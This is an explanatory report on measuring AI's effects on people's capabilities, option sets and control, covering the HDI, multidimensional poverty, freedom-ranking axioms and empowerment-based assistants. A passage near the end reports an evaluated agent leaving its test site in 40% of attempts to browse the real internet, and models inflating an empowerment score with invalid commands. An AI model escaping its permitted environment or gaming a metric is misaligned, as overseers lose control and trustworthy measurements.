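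Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, discuss a case in which an algorithm makes young people lonelier and they see their friends less often. The young people are still free to go out, at least in principle, but Jenkins and Nericcio think an assessor can treat the fall in socialising as a loss of capability. This is plausible if the friends have all moved online and there is nobody left to go out with. If the young people found something they liked better, the same figures would reflect a change in taste.

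A partial remedy is to record whether people had alternatives. Sen's concept of a "refined functioning" distinguishes choosing to do something from doing it because there was no other option. In the advice-office case, the town could ask residents who didn't use the AI service whether they had tried to.

### The Human Development Index

UNDP's Human Development Index (HDI) is the best-known measure that the approach has inspired. It combines achieved health, education and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

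- Health = (life expectancy at birth − 20) ÷ 65.
- Education = the average of two fractions: the years of schooling a child can expect ÷ 18, and the years that adults have completed ÷ 15.
- Income = [ln(income per person) − ln(100)] ÷ [ln(75,000) − ln(100)], with income in dollars adjusted for differences in prices between countries.

HDI = (Health × Education × Income)<sup>1/3</sup>

In a country where life expectancy is 72, the health score is 52 ÷ 65, or 0.80. If children can expect 12.6 years of school and adults have had 7.5, the education score is the average of 0.7 and 0.5, or 0.60. An income of $10,000 per person gives an income score of 0.70. The HDI is the cube root of the product of the three scores, about 0.69.

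Multiplying the scores means that a country can't fully make up for very poor health with high income. The logarithm means that an extra $1,000 raises the HDI more in a poor country than in a rich one. The formula still implies a rate of exchange between money and years of life, one that few people would say they had chosen. In this example, doubling income to $20,000 raises the HDI to about 0.73, as would adding nearly eight years of life expectancy.

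The Human Development Index (HDI) leaves out too much to be a good measure of AI's effects. It omits political freedom, safety, friendship and control over one's time, and its national averages hide people such as a resident without a phone. It also counts years of schooling, which can be the same for students who let a chatbot do their homework and students who learn the material. The UN Development Programme, which publishes the index, advises looking at learning outcomes when AI is used in education, instead of only adding years.

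The index also responds to many factors at once, so it can't show whether AI has helped or harmed human development. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*, the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. At the current pace, the world will reach UNDP's threshold for very high development around 2060 instead of 2030. The slowdown coincided with the spread of AI, but UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns* cites conflict, food insecurity and an unstable climate.

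### Counting each person's deprivations

Sabina Alkire and James Foster's counting method, published in 2011, assesses each person separately, so it can detect when one person has several disadvantages. The researcher chooses a set of indicators, and a minimum level and weight for each. A person's deprivation score is the total weight of the indicators on which they fall below the minimum. People whose score reaches a second cutoff, k, count as poor.

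UNDP and a research group at Oxford produce a global index of multidimensional poverty. It gives each person a deprivation score based on ten indicators of health, education and living standards, and counts people as poor if their score is at least one third. The index is the share of people who are poor multiplied by the average score among the poor. UNDP reports that the number of people in multidimensional poverty has recently risen for the first time since measurement began in 2010.

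This example applies the method to five residents of the town, using invented figures. The council gives equal weight to secure housing, medical care, enough food, and a school place or training. It counts anyone who lacks at least two of these as poor.

| Resident | Things lacking with the old office | Things lacking with the AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 1 | 0 |
| Shopkeeper | 1 | 0 |
| Carer | 2 | 1 |
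| Pensioner | 2 | 2 |
| Resident without a phone | 2 | 4 |
| Share who are poor (H) | 60% | 40% |
| Average score of the poor (A) | 50% | 75% |
| H × A | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The final score is unchanged because the carer has escaped poverty but the resident without a phone now lacks everything, and the two changes cancel out. A council that published only H would report an improvement. Publishing H and A together shows that poverty has become less common but more severe, and a breakdown by group would show who is affected.

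The method misses some changes. It ignores people who are below the cutoff both before and after, so it doesn't record what the student and the shopkeeper each gained. It would also ignore a service that took one thing away from each of a thousand comfortable residents. Each indicator is pass or fail, so someone who goes from a damp flat to the street keeps the same housing score if the flat already failed. The method also usually relies on achieved functionings, so someone who has turned down medical treatment on religious grounds may look the same as someone who couldn't get it.

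### Capability tests for AI systems

London and Heidari use minimum levels of capability to test whether an AI system may affect someone at all. In their view, each person is entitled to at least one way of living that meets the minimum for every basic capability, and they use Nussbaum's list of ten as an example. An interaction with an AI system fails the test if it leaves someone with no such life within reach when she had one before. The test applies to each individual, so gains for other people can't justify a failure. If the old advice office was the only way the resident without a phone could claim the money she needs for food, replacing it with the typed service would fail the test.

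The test is deliberately weak. A system that reduced a person's acceptable ways of living from a thousand to one would pass. London and Heidari accept that people may give up some options in return for other benefits, and they add a second condition that protects each person's considered plan for her life. Applying it requires knowing her goals, which the model represents as separate scores for, say, family and career. The model does not add the scores up, because some people refuse to trade one goal for the other. So only the first condition can be assessed without knowing her goals, once someone has set the minimums.

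In the model, a person's considered values are also distinct from her passing preferences. An app that keeps someone scrolling satisfies a preference but may not help her live the life she wants. London and Heidari do not intend software to check their conditions automatically, and they expect that trying this would raise both ethical and technical difficulties.

Jenkins and Nericcio's Human Impact Scorecard is closer to something a purchasing officer could use. The officer identifies the field in which the AI system will work and its goals, picks the capabilities relevant to those goals from a list of twelve adapted from Nussbaum and Sen, and finds an established measure for each. In one example, a hospital is choosing between two systems that detect eye disease in diabetics. One may miss more cases and the other may raise more false alarms, so the hospital can't choose on accuracy alone.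 It would use the scorecard to compare the consequences for patients' health and quality of life.

Assessors may miss losses if they let a field's goals decide what to measure. Software that detects eye disease is meant to improve health, so a scorecard would probably include any sight it saves, but it might not include what patients lose if they can no longer ask a doctor what a result means. People often lose general-purpose means through side effects like this, so assessors should also check the capabilities that a system was not meant to affect.

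Siapka (2026), in *AI as threat or friend to workers?*, applies the approach to jobs in the United Kingdom. She would ask whether productivity gains from AI expand what all citizens can do, whether people get real opportunities for meaningful work and leisure, and whether AI replaces dangerous or degrading tasks. The same software can pass or fail these tests depending on how an employer uses it. If it halves the time a report takes, the employer can send staff home earlier or ask for twice as many reports. Measured output would be higher with the second choice, but only the first gives workers more free time.

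Siapka also argues that the threat of automation can harm workers before any automation happens, since those who fear replacement may accept lower pay and worse conditions. Her essay offers no data on how common this is. Its emphasis on meaningful work also reflects a view about what makes a life good. London and Heidari describe someone who sees a job only as a way to earn money and is happiest camping and fishing. More pay or shorter hours might help that person more than a more fulfilling job would.

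### What people expect from AI

For its 2025 report, UNDP commissioned a survey of more than 21,000 people in 21 countries and 36 languages between November 2024 and January 2025. About a fifth of respondents were already using AI. In countries with a low or medium HDI, an average of 14% had used it in the previous month across education, health and work, and 66% expected to use it for these purposes within a year. In countries with a very high HDI, the figures were 19% and 46%.

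Among respondents, 61% expected AI to enhance their jobs, 51% expected it to automate them, and nearly four in ten expected both. UNDP's *Human Development progress slows to a 35-year low* reports that only 13% feared AI could lead to job losses. Men were more likely than women to use generative AI for work at every level of education. Older people were more likely than younger people to expect AI to reduce their control over their lives.

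These findings cover use and expectations, not capabilities. Someone who expects to use AI for medical advice may be gaining a second opinion or losing her only doctor. UNDP similarly argues that AI's effects depend on the choices governments and firms make, and recommends using AI to complement health workers where they are scarce.

The sample for UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* had a good spread of education, with about a quarter of respondents having completed primary school at most. But interviews were by telephone in 19 countries and online in the other two, Germany and the United States, according to the list of samples in the presentation of UNDP's *A matter of choice*. Neither method would have reached people who read poorly and have no phone, who are among those for whom conversion factors matter most.

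## Opportunities: how large is a person's set of options

Suppose an assessor could list everything a resident could obtain by choosing it, before and after an AI service arrives. The assessor would still need a rule for comparing the two lists to judge whether the resident's option set has grown. The simplest rule is to count the options, and counting is hard to avoid without some idea of what people might want.

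### Three assumptions that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank option sets by the freedom they give. Write A ≽ B if set A gives at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B if it gives more, and A ∼ B if the two give the same. Their ranking rests on three axioms, or basic assumptions:

- Equality of single options: {x} ∼ {y}. Someone with only one option has no choice, whatever the option is.
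- Two beat one: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
- Independence: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets, or taking it away again, doesn't change how they compare.

They also assume that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The only ranking that meets all these conditions is the one where A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as many options as B.

The proof starts with sets of the same size, such as {housing, school} and {tax, visa}, which stand for the kinds of help that two offices provide. Any single option gives as much freedom as any other, so {housing} ∼ {tax}. Adding school help to both gives {housing, school} ∼ {tax, school}. Similarly, {school} ∼ {visa}, and adding tax help to both gives {tax, school} ∼ {tax, visa}. The two offices therefore give the same freedom. The same argument works for any two sets of equal size, because an assessor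 can turn the first into the second by swapping one option at a time, and no swap changes the amount of freedom.

Now suppose A has more options than B. Since {x, y} ≻ {x}, adding the same options to both sides shows that any set gives more freedom when it gains an option. We can remove options from A until we have a subset A′ that is the same size as B. A′ gives the same freedom as B, by the swapping argument, and less freedom than A. So A ≻ B, and only the number of options matters.

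Pattanaik and Xu found the axioms plausible but called the principle that follows from them, which ranks sets of options by how many options they contain, "naive". None of the axioms mentions counting, but together they imply that help with an eviction and a medical appeal gives a person no more freedom than help with a parking permit and a library card, because each set contains two options.

Amartya Sen objected to treating all single options as equal. In his view, someone who can only walk home has more freedom than someone who can only hop home on one leg, because she would rather walk than hop. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had already shown in 1982 that cases like this lead to a contradiction. Suppose no reasonable person would rather hop. Being able to walk as well is a gain for someone who could only hop, so {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}. Being able to hop adds nothing for someone who can already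 walk, so {walk, hop} ∼ {walk}. But if single options are equal, then {walk} ∼ {hop}, which contradicts the first two statements taken together.

*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010) tests how much each axiom contributes by weakening the others. If two options only have to give at least as much freedom as one, the only new ranking allowed is one in which all sets give the same freedom. The paper then also weakens independence, so that adding the same option to both sets must not reverse their ranking but may produce a tie. The remaining rules all count options up to some limit. With a limit of ten, for example, the eleventh option adds nothing. All of these rules ignore what the options are and can't distinguish an eviction from a parking permit, so the proof depends mostly on the axiom that treats all single options alike.

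Counting options is reasonable when an assessor knows only how many there are, but assessors usually have some idea of what people might want.

### Rules that use what people might want

In this example, the old advice office helps with housing disputes, school places, tax returns and benefit claims. Version B of the AI service, in which every request succeeds, adds medical appeals, visas, business licences and consumer complaints. To show how the rules differ, the example also includes a cut-down service that covers everything Version B covers except housing disputes.

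The most cautious rule is set inclusion, under which one set of options gives at least as much freedom as another only if it contains every option in the other. Version B is therefore an improvement on the old office. The rule cannot rank the cut-down service, which removes one option and adds four.

Economists more often value a set of options by its best option, since a person will choose only one. Under this rule, if a resident is certain to need help only with housing, version B is no better for her than the old office, and the cut-down service is worthless to her. To apply the rule, the assessor must know what the resident wants.

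Foster shows that if we rank sets by averaging the number of options with the score of the best one, adding the same new option to two sets can reverse their ranking. Suppose one set has three options and its best scores 7, while another has four options and its best scores 5. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so the first set ranks higher. If both sets gain a new option that scores 8, the averages become 6 and 6.5, and the second set ranks higher.

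Foster's own rule, effective freedom, is for people who don't yet know what they will want. The assessor lists the preferences a person might turn out to have. One set of options gives at least as much effective freedom as another if, under every listed preference, its best option is at least as good as the other's. Suppose a resident might need help with a housing dispute, a school place or a medical appeal. Version B gives her more effective freedom than the old office because it is better for the medical appeal and no worse for the other two. The cut-down service is better in one case and worse in another, so the rule can't rank it against the old office.

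Kenneth Arrow wanted a rule that could rank any two sets, so in 1995 he proposed using probabilities. Let p<sub>j</sub> be the chance that a person turns out to have preference j, and let u<sub>j</sub>(a) be the value of option a to her if she does. The value of set A is:

U(A) = Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub> × max<sub>a in A</sub> u<sub>j</sub>(a)

For each preference the person might have, the assessor takes the value of the best option in the set, then averages these values, weighting each by how likely that preference is.

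Arrow's formula follows Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, which models people who choose a set of options now and one option from it later. Kreps assumed that a person never prefers a smaller set to a larger one that contains it. He also assumed that if adding some options to a set is of no use to her, adding them is still of no use once that set is enlarged. Anyone who meets both conditions chooses as if she were unsure of her future tastes and using a formula like Arrow's, but different lists of possible tastes may explain her choices equally well. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, modelled choices among a richer range of sets, which leaves essentially one list that fits.

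In the table below, the resident has a 50% chance of needing help with housing, 30% with a school place and 20% with a medical appeal. The help she needs is worth 10 to her, and any other help is worth nothing.

| Rule | Old office | Version B | Cut-down service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Set inclusion, compared with the old office | – | More | No verdict |
| Best option, if she is sure to need housing help | 10 | 10 | 0 |
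| Effective freedom, compared with the old office | – | More | No verdict |
| Arrow's expected value | 8 | 10 | 5 |

The cut-down service has more options than the old office but a lower expected value. The old office fails this resident only if she needs a medical appeal, and the cut-down service fails her only if she has a housing dispute, so the old office is better as long as housing disputes are more likely. An assessor could check which is more likely in the town's records without knowing what any particular resident wants.

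When the probabilities are uncertain, an assessor can check whether one set of options has the higher expected value whatever the probabilities are. Foster points out that if it does, that set also gives at least as much effective freedom as the other.

Most of these rules assume that people get what they choose. Arrow's formula can allow for failure. Half of all requests fail in version A, so that version would be worth 5 to this resident, less than the old office. Flexibility also depends on being able to wait before choosing. If she had to sign up for one kind of help in January, before knowing what she would need, she would choose housing, and both the old office and version B would be worth only 5.

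### What neutrality costs

Foster also turns effective freedom into a single number by counting the options that a set matches. A set matches an option if, under each preference the person might have, it contains something at least as good. For the resident in the example, the old office matches seven of the eight kinds of help. The exception is a medical appeal, which the office doesn't offer and she might need. The office doesn't offer visas either, but it still matches that option because she will never need one.

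The score depends on which preferences the assessor thinks are possible:

| What the resident might want | Old office | Version B | Cut-down service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing help, for certain | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Housing, school or medical help | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Anything, in any order of preference | 4 | 8 | 7 |

If only one preference ordering is possible, the score ranks sets by their best option. If every ordering is possible, a set can match only the options it contains, so the score counts those options. Effective freedom then ranks one set above another only if the first contains every option in the second, so it cannot compare a person's options before and after a service that adds some and removes others.

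Foster shows that Arrow's formula can also lead to counting options, if every possible ranking of the options is equally likely and an option's value is the number of options it beats or equals. Counting options therefore involves assumptions about what people want. It fits a world where a resident is as likely to value a library card above keeping her home as the reverse.

Strict neutrality thus leaves an assessor with a rule that either often gives no verdict or treats trivial and vital options alike. The alternative is to list what people might plausibly want. Jones and Sugden would include any preference that a reasonable person could have in the resident's position, so someone has to judge what is reasonable. The assessor could instead use the preferences people in the town actually have. That list is easier to compile, but it would shrink if people stopped wanting what they couldn't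 get.

### Do 50,000 similar songs add freedom?

Generative AI makes it easy to add options that hardly differ. Suppose a music service adds 50,000 AI-generated songs a day, most of them hard to tell apart. If freedom is measured by counting options, its subscribers have gained far more of it than the residents who gained four kinds of help. The count also depends on how finely the assessor divides the options, as it did with the service that handled forty kinds of tax form.

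One response is to count only essential options, which Puppe and Xu define in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings* as those whose removal would reduce freedom. To compare two sets, they combine them and count how many of each set's options are essential in the combined set. This excludes songs that nobody would choose. But it also excludes both of two identical songs, because a listener loses nothing when either one disappears, even though losing both would matter. Puppe and Xu can avoid this problem by assuming that people are never indifferent between two options, but then each near-copy may count as essential because someone slightly prefers it.

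Their rule can also rank sets of options in a cycle. Three mediocre tax apps rank above help with housing and schools, by three essential options to two. Help with housing and schools ranks above an excellent tax adviser, by two to one. But the adviser ranks above the three apps, because nobody who can use the adviser would need the apps.

Other measures account for how different the options are. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed sorting options into groups in which every option is similar to every other, then scoring a set by the smallest number of groups needed. If the 50,000 songs are all alike, they form one group and add at most one to the score. But this method treats any two options as either similar or not, with no degrees in between, so two distinct styles of dance music count for as much as dance music and Welsh hymns.

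*Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) compares sets of options by the range they cover. If songs differed only in tempo, the range would run from the slowest to the fastest, and another song in between would add nothing. This measure avoids rewarding near-copies, but a catalogue with only a very slow song and a very fast song would score as high as one that also had songs at every tempo in between.

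Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe's theory of diversity, published in 2002, is more flexible. The assessor lists the attributes that options can have and gives each attribute k a weight, λ<sub>k</sub>. The diversity of set A, V(A), is the total weight of the attributes that at least one option in it has:

V(A) = Σ λ<sub>k</sub>, over every attribute k found in A

Suppose an assessor gives being a dance track a weight of 2, and being in Welsh and being a hymn a weight of 3 each. If the catalogue already has dance music but no hymns and nothing in Welsh, another 50,000 dance tracks add nothing, while the first Welsh hymn adds 6. But if each dance track also has a unique melody with a weight of 0.001, the 50,000 tracks together add 50. When AI generates this much material, the result depends heavily on whether the assessor gives trivial differences no weight or a very small one. Plain counting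 is the special case in which each option's own identity is the only attribute that matters, and all identities have the same weight.

Ian Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) tries to measure freedom without judging which differences between options matter, by measuring physical movement instead. Carter divides space and time into small equal units and compares how much movement a person could bring about, and in what combinations, with how much other people prevent. Near-identical options add very little on this measure, because playing one song instead of another takes the same tap on a screen and moves the air in a room about as much. But the measure also gives very little weight to being able to play a banned political speech, for the same reason.

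The philosopher Charles Taylor had made a similar objection to purely quantitative measures. Traffic lights may prevent more movements than a ban on religion does, but the ban is a greater loss of freedom. One possible reply is that a government can enforce such a ban only by also restricting meetings, publishing and travel. Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), argues that this kind of measure also needs weights for how important the options are. Adding those weights handles the political speech and traffic light examples but gives up the neutrality that made a physical measure attractive.

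### When extra options do harm

Nearly all these rules imply that an extra option can't reduce a person's freedom. The usual argument, according to the Pomona College course notes *Dworkin on Choice*, is that nobody has to take an option she doesn't want. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who devised the island auction) rejected this argument in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982).

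The most common harm from extra options is the effort of choosing. The forum post *Harmful Options* explains that extra options shouldn't otherwise hurt a rational person, because she can ignore a new option if she knows it is worse than her current one. One reader replied that people often don't know whether a new option is worse. For example, someone who has to open one of two doors, without knowing which one has a tiger behind it, is worse off if a third door with another tiger behind it is added.

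AI-generated songs could give a listener more music she would love while making it harder to find by chance. Suppose she would love 1,000 of the 10,000 songs in a streaming service's catalogue, so a random pick has a 10% chance of pleasing her. The service then adds 90,000 AI-generated songs, of which she would love 900. She now has nearly twice as many songs to love, but a random pick has only a 1.9% chance of being one of them. Whether she benefits depends on how well she can search the catalogue.

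Arlegi and Dimitrov (2005), in *On freedom, lack of information and the preference for easy choices*, account for this problem in their measures. One of their rules counts the options a person knows enough about to judge and subtracts the number she doesn't. The old office scores 4. If residents understand only the four familiar services at first, version B scores 4 − 4 = 0. Once they understand three of the four new ones, it scores 7 − 1 = 6 and overtakes the old office. Another of their rules leaves out the unfamiliar options, so version B would never score below the old office. The choice between these rules depends on whether unfamiliar options hinder people.

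Experiments offer little support for the view that having more options generally makes people worse off. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd analysed 50 studies of "choice overload" in 2010 and found an average effect of almost zero, though more options helped in some studies and did harm in others. In 2015, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman found that the effect depends on how difficult the decision is, how complex the options are, whether people already know what they like, and whether they have to choose or are only browsing. Most of this research concerns shopping and measures only short-term effects.

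People can also avoid the effort of choosing by letting someone else do it. An AI assistant that narrows 400 insurance policies to five good ones makes the larger set easier to use, if it selects them in the customer's interest.

Some people want fewer options because they expect to choose badly later. For example, a gambler may ask a casino to refuse him entry. Kreps assumes that a larger set is never worse, so his model excludes the gambler, but Dekel and colleagues allow for people who prefer to commit themselves. Being able to commit is itself an option, so the gambler's case doesn't show that he should have had fewer options from the start. An AI companion app could offer a similar option by letting users set a nightly limit that they can't cancel the same night.

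An extra option can also expose someone to pressure. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gives the example of the secret ballot. A voter who can't prove how she voted can't sell her vote or show someone who threatens her that she complied. If she could ask for a receipt, other people could demand to see it.

One of Gerald Dworkin's examples, which Pomona College's notes also discuss, is prenatal testing. Where abortion is legal, tests for conditions such as Down's syndrome give parents more choice over whether to have a child with the condition. Parents who would have had the child anyway may now face blame for their decision. If they refuse the test, others may blame them for that too.

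In both cases, the new option takes an old one away. The voter can no longer vote without anyone being able to demand proof, and the parents can no longer have the child without seeming to have chosen the condition. If the assessor counts the lost options, the new set doesn't contain everything in the old one, so set inclusion no longer shows an improvement.

AI could remove some options by adding others. Suppose an insurer offers a discount to customers who let an AI system search their messages for signs of illness. If most healthy customers accept, the insurer may assume that those who refuse are ill and charge them more. Customers would then have the option of a discount, but could no longer keep their messages private at the old price.

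## Control: how much a person's actions determine what happens

Control measures account for the chance that people don't get what they choose, which most rules for comparing option sets do not. The best-known measure, information-theoretic empowerment, comes from research on robots and animals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment* (2005) introduced it so that researchers would not have to design a new goal for every machine and situation.

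Empowerment is based on the idea that being prepared is useful whatever happens. In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the concept, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no wine to open.

### From uncertainty to control

The measure treats the world as a communication channel, with a person's action as the input and a later state of the world as the output. The channel carries a lot of information when different actions reliably lead to different results, because someone who sees only the result can then work out what the person did. It carries none when the result is the same whatever she does, or varies at random regardless of her action.

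Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If each outcome s has probability p(s), the entropy is:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log<sub>2</sub> p(s)

A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, a yes-or-no event with a 90% chance has 0.47 bits, and a certainty has none. The mutual information between an action, A, and a later state, S, is the amount of uncertainty about S that disappears once we know A:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

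Suppose three tenants each set their heating switch to "on" half the time, at random.

| What the heating does | Uncertainty about the heating | Uncertainty left once we know the switch | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the switch | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Does the opposite 10% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Comes on at random half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

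The heating varies equally in all three flats, but the third tenant has no control over it.

Information-theoretic empowerment is the highest mutual information that any pattern of actions could produce, starting from the current state, s<sub>0</sub>:

E(s<sub>0</sub>) = max<sub>p(a)</sub> I(A; S | s<sub>0</sub>)

Here p(a) is the probability of taking action a. Over a longer period, A is a whole sequence of actions and S is the state at the end. Without the maximum, a tenant who always leaves the heating on would score zero, even though her switch works. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) compare this to studying what an animal's body could do while ignoring how the animal behaves. They count only effects the animal can perceive.

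When nothing is random, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinct results, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes. The measure is then a count of options expressed in bits, and it has the same weaknesses as counting.

### Twice the services, less control

The old advice office, with four sure outcomes, scores 2 bits. Version B of the AI service, with eight, scores 3 bits.

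In version A, half of all requests fail. If a resident is equally likely to make each of the eight requests, nothing happens half the time and each kind of help arrives one time in sixteen. The entropy of the result is 2.5 bits. Once we know what she asked for, the only uncertainty is whether the request worked, which is 1 bit. The difference is 1.5 bits, or 0.5 × log<sub>2</sub> 8, which is the highest value any pattern of requests can give. So the number of services has doubled, but control has fallen from 2 bits to 1.5. Requests in version A would have to succeed two-thirds of the time to match the old office.

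The type of failure also matters. If a failed request brought one of the other seven kinds of help at random instead of nothing, version A would score only 0.6 bits. By this measure, people have less control when an AI service fails by returning a wrong result than when it fails by returning nothing.

Residents may disagree with the score. Someone with a housing dispute goes from certain help to a 50% chance of it, while someone with a medical appeal goes from no chance of help to a 50% chance. The score doesn't account for how many residents are in each position.

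### Effective empowerment

Effective empowerment is the same kind of quantity, calculated from how a person actually behaves rather than as a maximum over all the ways they could behave. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses it partly because an assistant can estimate it by watching what people do, whereas finding the maximum would require knowing how the world responds to things people never do. The paper takes the mutual information between a person's current action and the state at a randomly chosen later time, then adds this up over successive moments, giving later moments less weight.

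The two measures can differ greatly. A resident who always asks for housing help has an effective empowerment of zero because her requests never vary, even though she has lost no options. With version B, a resident scores 1.49 bits if she asks for housing help half the time, school help 30% of the time and medical help 20% of the time, and the full 3 bits if she picks requests at random.

The resident with the least purpose therefore gets the highest score. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes maximising this kind of information as the opposite of pursuing a goal, because it requires randomness, which people pursuing a goal usually avoid.

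Effective empowerment is more informative when it is measured across many people with different aims, or for one person whose aims change, because their actions then vary with their aims. But the score could still fall either because a system has stopped responding to people's choices or because people have settled into a habit. To tell which, an assessor would need to check which options were still open.

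### Assistance without inferring goals

Du and colleagues compared their control-increasing assistant with one that infers people's goals. In one simulation, heavy blocks trapped a person in the centre of a grid, and an assistant that could move the blocks did not know which square she wanted to reach. When the goal-inferring assistant had only two candidate squares, including the right one, she always succeeded, in 2.6 moves on average. When it treated every square as a candidate, she succeeded only half the time. In the failures, it put a block on her goal, and she then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues. The assistant that maximised her empowerment always got her there, but she needed 4.8 moves on average.

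In another experiment, 20 people played a video game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override their controls but could not see the flags. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one also rewarded for keeping the craft controllable. This reward was a rough substitute for empowerment, based on how widely the craft's final position varied across ten random continuations of the flight. The copilot learnt to steady the craft, but when the researchers gave the reward too much weight, it kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing.

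*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* extended the approach to more complicated settings, all with simulated people, including a cooking game. In a cramped kitchen, its assistant helped the simulated partner score 91 points on average, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 39 for one that inferred the partner's goal.

### When more control means more of what people want

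The same paper's theorem linking control to success takes the following form. Let J be the average reward that people obtain across all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let E be their effective empowerment over a long enough period, and let β measure how consistently they choose the better action. Then:

J ≥ (e/β) × √E

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. The theorem's two main assumptions are that people's possible goals cover all states of the world evenly and that every state can be reached.

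The proof has two steps. First, if every state remains reachable, a single action has almost no lasting effect of its own, but it can still carry information about the distant future by revealing the person's goal, which will keep shaping what she does. Second, her actions reveal her goal only to the extent that they affect her expected reward. So if her actions carry a lot of information about the distant future, they must also be earning her some reward.

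The result is a lower bound on J, so raising E does not guarantee that J will rise. The bound could go from 0.2 to 0.3 while people's actual average reward fell from 0.6 to 0.5. The theorem also covers only the person the assistant serves, not others who may lose control as a result.

If people are likelier to want some states than others, an assistant can raise E by giving them more control over things hardly anyone wants and less over things nearly everyone wants. According to the paper, E would then need a correction in favour of the likelier states. That correction would require guessing people's goals, which the method was meant to avoid.

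The assumption about reachable states fails when an event is irreversible, such as a death or the loss of a family home to a developer. One action can then determine the distant future, so the first step of the proof no longer holds. Many of the losses that matter most in real deployments are irreversible.

People also limit their own options on purpose. In the paper's example, a couple have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that only maximised their control might discourage them from having the child. An assessor can reduce this problem by not counting restrictions that people chose for themselves, but that is difficult if the assistant advised them on the choice.

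### Coding assistants that know when to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. Such assistants often write a long passage that includes a wrong guess about what the programmer wants, which she then has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop when it reached a real decision.

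Researchers took 4,138 programming problems with solutions written by a language model that stood in for a human. A second language model estimated how likely each possible continuation was from a random point in each solution. The researchers trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold, which was about 80% in the main simulations. The assistant therefore learnt to stop once the next piece of code was no longer nearly certain.

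The researchers tested the method on 554 new problems with simulated programmers. In one set of tests, the programmer solved 17.6% of problems with the new assistant and at most 7% with other versions of the same model. With a different simulated programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17%.

Eighteen people then tried the new assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit, without knowing which was which. Most (78%) said they would rather use the new one. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the other assistant, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The new assistant also interrupted them less, with about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, and its suggestions were about half as long.

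This is good evidence that people like an assistant that leaves decisions to them, but weaker evidence that they gained control, because the human study measured preferences and editing, not whether people could build more of what they wanted. The training method also used predictability as a substitute for empowerment. A programmer's next word can't carry more information about the future than its own entropy, so she has little control to lose when the code is predictable. But unpredictable code may also give her little control, since a variable's name can be hard to guess and have no effect on what the program does.

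### Measuring control from records

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a method for estimating effective empowerment from written records of what an agent saw and did. The software learns to match each moment with later ones, both with and without information about the agent's action. The estimate is how much that information improves the match. In two simple games where the researchers could also calculate effective empowerment directly, the estimates closely followed the calculated values, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

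The agents in this study were AI systems, but the same approach could in principle use records of people using an AI service. In tests on copies of four real websites, agents with higher estimated empowerment completed more tasks on three of the sites. On the fourth, an online shop, estimated empowerment was unrelated to task completion, possibly because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site.

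Two other failures would matter more in a study of people. One model scored well on a discussion site partly because it left the test site in 40% of its attempts and browsed the real internet. In a simulated customer-service task, smaller models scored higher than a larger one because they kept inventing invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. A resident struggling with a broken benefits website could score high for the same reason.

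The method was better at identifying moments when an agent gained access to something. In one experiment, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page before they could manage an online shop. Entering valid details scored 0.27 bits on average, and entering invalid ones scored −0.09. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative score also gives an idea of the estimation error. A similar estimate for people might show when a service locks them out, even if nobody had thought to look for that.

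### A remote control with unlabelled buttons

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* describes a remote control for the universe that comes with no explanation of its buttons. If it has 1,000 buttons, each with a different effect, its owner has almost 10 bits of information-theoretic empowerment, even without knowing what any button does. Effective empowerment does not solve this problem, since someone who presses buttons at random gets the same score.

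A scrambled menu raises the same difficulty. Suppose version B of the AI service delivered a visa whenever a resident asked for housing help, a school place whenever she asked for a visa, and so on. It would still score 3 bits, because each request would lead to a different result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with two goals and two interfaces. One interface gives people what they want 90% of the time and the other never does, but in both cases the results carry 0.9 bits of information about people's goals.

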